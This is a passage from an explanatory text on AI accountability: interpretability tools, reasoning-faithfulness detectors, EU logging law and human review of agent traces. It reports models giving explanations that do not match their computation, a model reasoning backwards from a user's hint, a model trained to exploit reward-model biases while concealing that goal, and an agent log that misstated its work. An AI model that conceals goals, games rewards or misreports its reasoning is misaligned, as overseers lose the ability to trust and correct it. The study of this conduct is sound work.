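Patching tests one hypothesis at a time, and a model offers far too many places to try. An attribution graph suggests where to look. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features take the place of the original neurons. For the prompt they are studying, they also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The input to each feature $t$ is then a simple sum over earlier features $s$,

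$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum is a link in the graph. With invented numbers, the links into a "say Austin" feature might be:

| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | | 0.8 |
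| Total | | 4.0 |

The error node makes up the difference between the replacement model and the original. It has no incoming links, and nobody can interpret it.

An attribution graph looks like a provenance graph with features in place of documents and tool calls. But it covers only one output token, and its links are inferred. These links describe the replacement model, so each is a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it by intervention.

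### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried digits to add 36 and 59, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it had worked out the rough size of the answer and the last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a lookup-table feature for that pair of digits, which led to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

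When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92, using the last digit of 6 + 6, so this description of the circuit is not exact.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum again within the conversation in which the model described carrying, and found the same features as before.

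| Account | What it contains | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution log | The question, the answer 95, and the later explanation | The model received and produced these words |
| The model's explanation | Add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens | A correct way to add 36 and 59 |
| Attribution graph and interventions | Rough size and last digit found in parallel, then combined | Part of how the model got 95 |

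The log is faithful, but it doesn't record how the model added. The explanation is partly right, since the model did use the last digit of 6 + 9, but the graph contains no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations but learned to add by a separate process. The model could therefore give a false account without hiding anything.

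Interpretability can also reveal addition in outputs that don't look like arithmetic. The lookup-table feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 plus the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9, so it ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. An execution log of that call would show the citation but no sign of addition.

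In another example, a user asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and mentioned having got 4. In its reasoning, the model gave 0.8 as the cosine. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and suppressing the features on that path made 0.8 less likely. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's answer and found that the reasoning changed with it. That experiment could have revealed the dependence without the graph, but the graph also showed how the hint had its effect.

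### What each approach requires

| | Provenance record | Mechanistic interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | The steps of a run | The computation inside the model |
| Unit | A document, model call or tool call | A feature, neuron or attention component |
| Access needed | The harness, a gateway or the operating system | The weights and activations |
| Cost per output | Usually a few per cent of extra running time | In 2025, a few hours of a researcher's work on a short prompt |
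| What counts as evidence | A recorded step, ideally confirmed by a second recorder | An intervention that has the predicted effect |
| Typical failure | A missing or false entry | A readable account of something the model doesn't do |

The estimate of hours of work comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) and applies to prompts of only tens of words. It excludes training the transcoder, which researchers do once for each model. Some of the work has since become easier to automate. In one recent case study, researchers had Claude Haiku pick out the features related to distress from a list of candidates. Still, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full mechanistic understanding of long agent runs as far beyond current capabilities, and narrower targets, such as the circuits behind following harmful instructions, as realistic in the near term.

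### What the replacement model leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely their replacement models match the originals:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts on which the replacement chose the same next token, in an 18-layer research model | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' output, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| The same for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Completeness score of a representative graph | 0.80 |
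| Replacement score of the same graph | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect | 0.72 |

The 50% comes from a fairly hard test, because the researchers used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, and the replacement model had no error nodes to correct it. Once they add error nodes for a particular prompt, the two models agree exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder missed, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanation is good.

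The two graph scores measure how much the error nodes contribute. In the invented Austin example, 0.8 of the 4.0 units of input came from an error node, leaving 80% from features. The completeness score averages shares like this across the graph, giving more weight to important nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt. If the Texas and capital features also got 20% of their input from error nodes, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence on "say Austin" would trace back to the prompt, and the share would be smaller still in longer chains.

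Error nodes sometimes make a graph impossible to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a misspelled request for malware, but almost every node at the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A replacement model can also match the original's activations while computing them differently. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lack of mechanistic faithfulness. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. They therefore intervene in the original model rather than relying on the graph alone.

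Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, the model answered "(B)". The graph traced this to the "(B)" in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns. The same gap could easily appear in a graph of a model's decision to approve or refuse a refund. The graph might trace "approve" to words in the refund policy but omit why the model attended to those words. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for making such graphs, still fixes the attention patterns and lists attention as future work.

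### Tests of the tools in 2026

Two auditors who study the same output should get the same explanation, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B more than once, from different random weights. They checked which features recurred and which closely matched a single neuron of the original model.

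In a transcoder with about a million features, roughly 11,500 matched a neuron, and 10,500 of these (91%) had a close match in another training run. About 1% of the remaining features did. With 32,000 features the gap was smaller: 94% of the features that matched a neuron had a close match in another run, compared with 9% of the rest. An explanation built on features that don't recur may therefore depend on which training run the auditor used, although two runs could also divide up the same concept differently.

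Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made worse replacement models than transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's results were more favourable to neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, added a small trained correction, and got next-token predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders gave. The transcoders were better at reproducing the layer's output, so some of what they capture apparently makes little difference to what the model does. Transcoders also represent narrow concepts better. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

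The tools also become outdated when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited a single fact in a model and then analysed it with a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score by only about 0.06, because the error nodes accounted for what the transcoder could no longer explain. Prompts about related facts that hadn't changed showed no such drop. Training the transcoder further on general text didn't fix the problem. An auditor who wants to explain the refund therefore needs the exact weights of model-a-0312 and a transcoder made for them, and has to get the version name from the execution log.

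### Comparing activations with written reasoning

An auditor may not need a full explanation of a decision to find out whether a model's written reasoning is reliable. Researchers can look in the model's activations for signs that the written reasoning has diverged from the computation. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do this with a system called VERITAS. It uses a "Jacobian lens" to estimate which words a set of activations makes a model more likely to produce later.

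They divide each chain-of-thought into five parts. For each part and each layer, they measure how strongly the activations point towards words associated with faithful reasoning in labelled examples, such as "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier then labels the reasoning faithful or unfaithful based on these measurements, including how they change across layers and parts.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful texts that the classifier labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

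| Test set | Using Qwen3 4B | Using Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with misleading hints | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Algebra | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Logic | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Hard biomedical questions | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Average of the best competing method | 0.655 | 0.644 |

An average near 0.75 is an improvement, but it is too low to establish that any one text is unfaithful. Suppose 20 of 100 chains-of-thought are unfaithful and the classifier gets 75% of each kind right. It would flag 15 of the 20 unfaithful ones and 20 of the 80 faithful ones, so fewer than half of its 35 flags would be correct. The flags could still help an auditor choose which runs to examine.

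The bigger problem is that Wang, He and colleagues got the activations by running finished chains-of-thought through Qwen and Llama, and other models had written most of those texts. VERITAS therefore mostly measured how one model processes another's reasoning, and couldn't have observed the computation that produced it. It may have picked up cues in the questions and texts that a reader could in principle find too. One practical advantage is that an auditor could use it on reasoning from a closed model. But Du and colleagues found that the text of a reasoning step only partly reveals whether the step mattered, which limits any method that works from the text. The language models used as judges for comparison were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and did no reasoning of their own, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

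Wang, He and colleagues mention two other methods from 2026 that use circuits. Zhao and colleagues make an attribution graph for each reasoning step and check its structure for signs of an error. Shen and colleagues compare a graph of a model's internal reasoning with a graph of the reasoning in the text. If the internal graph comes from the model that wrote the text, this second method is closer to the comparison the manager needs.

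Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model acted on it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave agents a small file system in which some files were locked and background events kept changing the locks. With reasoning switched off, the researchers asked the model directly whether a file was locked and compared the probabilities it gave to "locked" and "unlocked". This comparison was a limited guide to what the agent did, and the answer and the action depended on different parts of the prompt. The refund assistant's activations would almost certainly contain information about the customer's following, because the memo was in its input, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant used it.

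### What accountability requires

Researchers disagree about whether holding a company responsible for what its system does requires looking inside the model. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that the inside of the model is mostly the wrong place to look. A company that deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and others can examine that judgment, along with the system's design, inputs, outputs and results. People hold one another responsible without knowing how human brains reach decisions. Kroll thinks careful testing does more to make software understandable than mechanical explanations, which can be just-so stories that lend credibility to a bad system.

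Kroll gives an example similar to the refund case. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and so are more likely to repay. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a lender should find and reject such a model during validation. Similarly, a large online following doesn't make an item faulty. On this view, the manager should ask who allowed staff memos into the assistant's input, why they did so, and whether anyone tested the assistant with and without the memos before customers used it.

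An execution log alone isn't enough to answer those questions. In a later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll therefore calls for records of how and why a system was made, as well as what it did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and human decisions led to a behaviour. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) adds that focusing on the model can hide the rest of the process, and that explanations often put the burden of understanding and challenging them on the people affected.

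The opposing argument is that these records don't show how the model computed its decision. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a method that explains agents' decisions from logs alone, so it works with any model. Applied to the refund, such a method would not establish whether the approval depended on the memo. This gap can matter a great deal to someone seeking redress. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) predicts that opacity will remain one of the most critical obstacles for victims who have to prove what caused their harm.

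Process records may also miss a motive that nobody suspects. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal this goal. One such bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A log would have recorded these verses but not the goal behind them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature related to the biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only 1 of 100 cases when the same text lacked the chat format. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

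This is the best evidence that internal analysis can add something to an audit, but the researchers knew the goal was there because a team had planted it. Finding an unknown goal among millions of features would be harder. The model also tended to recommend chocolate in recipes, mostly because of other pathways, so even a correct account of the hidden goal explained only part of its behaviour.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates who is to blame for a harm from who must pay compensation, and argues that the two questions require different information. If a shop has promised to compensate every customer whom its assistant wrongly refuses, it can pay once it knows that the item was faulty and the refusal broke the policy. Deciding whether an engineer was careless requires evidence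 of what the engineer knew and tested, but neither decision necessarily requires tracing a circuit inside the model.

Provenance records and mechanistic interpretability both leave some questions unanswered. Execution logs often omit permissions, a gap that *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also notes. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that a traced record can link actions to the parties behind them without showing whether the actions were justified. An attribution graph can't show that either. Even if it proved that the memo had caused the approval, someone would still have to check the refund policy to decide whether the approval was wrong.

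### Looking inside the refund decision

Process records and reruns are enough for the shop to decide what to do about the staff memo. If the reruns show that the memo raises the approval rate, the shop can stop giving the assistant such memos without having to learn which features they activate.

Like the reruns, internal analysis wouldn't completely settle the dispute about 7 April. At best, a graph would explain why approval had a high probability, but the outcome also depended on random draws. The provider would have to do the analysis, and the input is much longer than those in Anthropic's examples.

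The provider might discover which part of the memo mattered. If the effect passed through features for bad publicity, a customer who mentioned writing a newspaper column could activate the same features with no memo on file, and removing the memos would not remove that bias. If the effect instead passed through features for instructions from staff, a memo asking the assistant to be strict might lead it to refuse valid claims. The shop could test both possibilities by rerunning the assistant, but only after someone had thought of them.

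## Legal duties to keep records, and how well people can use them

The manager needs records from before the disputed run to find out who put staff memos into the assistant's input. The execution log for 7 April records that the agent was version 2.3, but not what changed in that version or who approved the change.

### Versions, settings and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) sets out what an organisation has to record beyond single runs. In one scenario, an invented bank makes a mortgage assistant called BankGPT by fine-tuning a provider's model on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's own mortgage policies, then releases it to some of its customers. The assistant explains products and estimates what people can afford, while human loan officers make the decisions. Months later, a customer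 who followed its advice learns that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income.

The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live that day, and which settings and prompt template it used (the template is the fixed text where the software inserts each customer's message). They also need to know which customers had access, who approved the release, and whether anyone made emergency fixes afterwards. In many organisations, these facts are spread across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

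Ojewale and colleagues want them in one time-ordered trail. Software adds the technical events automatically, such as the end of a training run or a change of settings. People add their decisions as separate events, including approvals and "risk waivers", which permit an exception for a limited time or purpose. Each decision has an owner, a reason and a scope, and shares an ID with the model or deployment it concerns. For the shop, part of such a trail might look like this:

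| Date | Event | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March | Approval | Head of customer service approves version 2.2 for refunds up to €100 |
| 16 March | Model change | model-a-0312 replaces the earlier model |
| 24 March | Settings change | Version 2.3 adds staff memos to the customer-file search |
| 7 April | Refund | Link to the execution log |

The memos entered the assistant's input two weeks before the disputed refund, in a version of the assistant that has no approval in the trail. Nobody may have approved that version, or someone may have approved it by email and never recorded it. The software could prevent this ambiguity by blocking deployment of each version until its approval is in the trail. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar rule for high-risk systems.

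Any reason given in an approval is only the approver's account, so it needs the same caution as the assistant's "because the item is faulty". Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. The bank would still have to read the logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice.

### The EU's record-keeping rules

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for logs of this kind. They apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A refund assistant is in neither group, so these rules don't require the shop to keep logs. BankGPT would be high-risk if the bank intended it to evaluate people's creditworthiness. Answering general questions about mortgages probably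 wouldn't count, but estimating what a particular customer can afford is close to evaluating their creditworthiness.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
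| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 86 | The deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI systems in Annex III. An amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

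Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the article before then.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to decide for themselves which events are relevant.

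A recruitment system could therefore log the time and score of each application but not the text the model read. Its provider could argue that this log served all three purposes, even though an auditor couldn't use it to rerun a decision.

The article doesn't explicitly require logs to be accurate or complete, or to show what an output depended on, and it doesn't mention tamper evidence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but a provider editing its own log isn't an outsider. The Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. This makes falsifying a log risky, but an authority first has to discover the falsification, which hash chains and outside witnesses can help it do.

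Standards may fill some of these gaps. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a European draft of May 2026 on logging under the AI Act, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". This is much closer to faithfulness than the usual meaning, that nobody has changed the record. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, so a credit check that never ran could be something to log. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

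The same draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this standard for a biased credit model, since the model can match the marketed version and stay within its intended purpose while being biased. Showing that an irrelevant fact changed a decision would need further evidence.

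The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft from November 2025, lists logging triggers, including user requests, software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and human interventions. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that this text had reached the final draft stage. The European standard is meant to build on ISO/IEC 24970 and connect it to the AI Act's requirements.

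Neither logging standard was ready in time for the original deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had been published, the one on quality management. CEN plans to publish the two logging standards in May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Companies don't have to follow them. But once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so many providers will probably use the standard to decide what counts as an adequate log.

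### A right to an explanation

Article 86 gives rights to people affected by a decision, not to auditors. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's output, and the refusal seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the process and of the main elements of the decision.

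The bank could reply that the system assessed the application as risky because of low income, and that a loan officer accepted the assessment. This explanation is clear and may be true, but if the only source for "because of low income" is text the model generated, nobody has tested whether a higher income would have changed the assessment. A court might decide that an explanation must be true to be meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how a deployer should establish what the decision depended on.

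### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate companies that develop the most powerful models, not the banks and shops that use them. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In California, they include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

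Neither law requires a log of each run. A wrongly refused loan or a biased refund decision would almost never count as a critical safety incident, so these laws would not require a record that the affected customer could request. A developer still needs detailed logs to notice an incident and describe it accurately, so one that keeps few logs may detect and report fewer incidents.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

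A log detailed enough to rerun a decision contains everything the model read, which may include a customer's health problems or complaints about a neighbour. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata to raw text. This protects customers, but the shop needs the full input to rerun the assistant with the memo removed.

EU data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, except when another law requires the company to keep it or when it is needed for legal claims. A bank with a high-risk system could use the first exception to keep a log for the period the AI Act requires. The shop has no such duty, so if the customer asks it to erase the conversation, it would need another reason to refuse, such as an actual dispute about the refund.

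The shop can reduce the conflict by treating parts of the record differently. For example, it could store full inputs for a few months under strict access controls, and keep versions, approvals and outcomes for years. It could also encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the text must be deleted. Ojewale and colleagues add that the trail should record who inspects it, and that logs shouldn't be used as an excuse to monitor workers or users.

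A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. In June, a district judge upheld the order, which didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements.

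In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to preserve new logs, so OpenAI could resume deleting chats created after 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from some accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Designers of audit trails should therefore assume that outsiders may one day read any records that remain, and that a court can override a promise to delete them.

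### Reading an agent's trace

Most of these rules assume that someone can read a log and notice what went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's trace contained its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

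In the first study, participants worked with the agent on three tasks. They got 1 of 9 completed attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 when calculating the savings from an aquarium's annual passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Many participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

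One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The log was wrong, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct:

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Accuracy on all answers |
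| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 57% |
| Citation | A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% |

Each design had its own set of three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests a reason for the flowchart's poor result. A sensible list of steps can hide a mistake in carrying out one of them, just as a plausible chain-of-thought can hide the reason for a decision.

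For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the original trace and linked each to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged answers with the old display and with the new one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old display | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All judgements that were right | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
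| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface, but participants didn't recognise any more errors. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. They also became more confident in the mistakes they missed. With so few participants, the researchers' 95% interval for that increase in confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect.

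The green check marks may have contributed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface did too. An interface that checked requirements against an independent log might do better. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

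A better display can help people find facts in an agent's trace. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Accuracy rose from 80% with an existing dashboard to 93% with the new interface. The information they needed was in the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to judge whether an answer was right, which can depend on things missing from the trace, such as a web page the agent never opened or an assumption it never stated.

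Many people don't read the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. They also cite a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the agent's work. A company can't assume its staff will find mistakes just because they have access to the logs.

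### Searching thousands of transcripts

Some tools use a language model to search agents' transcripts when there are too many for a person to read. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs, let a user describe a behaviour in ordinary words, have a model look for it, and then read the passages the model picked out. Inspect Scout also lets users compare the model's results with transcripts that people have labelled.

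That comparison is necessary because a model can be good at one kind of reading and bad at another, so a successful check on one question doesn't validate a tool for a different one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used neither tool, but had a small Claude model do similar work. The model listed the steps that agents said they planned to take. Hand checks found that 138 of the 171 listed steps (81%) were in the text, and that the model had missed nothing in 41 of 50 passages. Some of the other listed steps came from plans that the agent was describing but not proposing to carry out. The same model failed when it had to judge whether the log supported an agent's claims.

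Users also have to check the transcripts that the model didn't flag. Suppose the shop searches 10,000 refund runs for cases where the assistant gave a reason outside the refund policy, and the model flags 200. Staff read 100 of these and find that 80 are correct, so the search has probably found about 160 real cases. They then read 100 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and find 2 cases the model missed. At that rate, it missed about

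$$9{,}800 \times \frac{2}{100} = 196$$

cases, more than it found. Because this estimate depends on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 690. Reading more unflagged runs would narrow the range, but checking only the flags would have suggested a reliable tool.

Searching the assistant's stated reasons can't reveal an influence that the assistant never mentions. To check whether the memos affect decisions, the shop could compare approval rates for customers with and without a memo. But staff may write memos mainly about unusual customers, whose requests might differ in other ways. If the rates differ, the shop would have reason to rerun some of the cases with memos, leaving the memos out.
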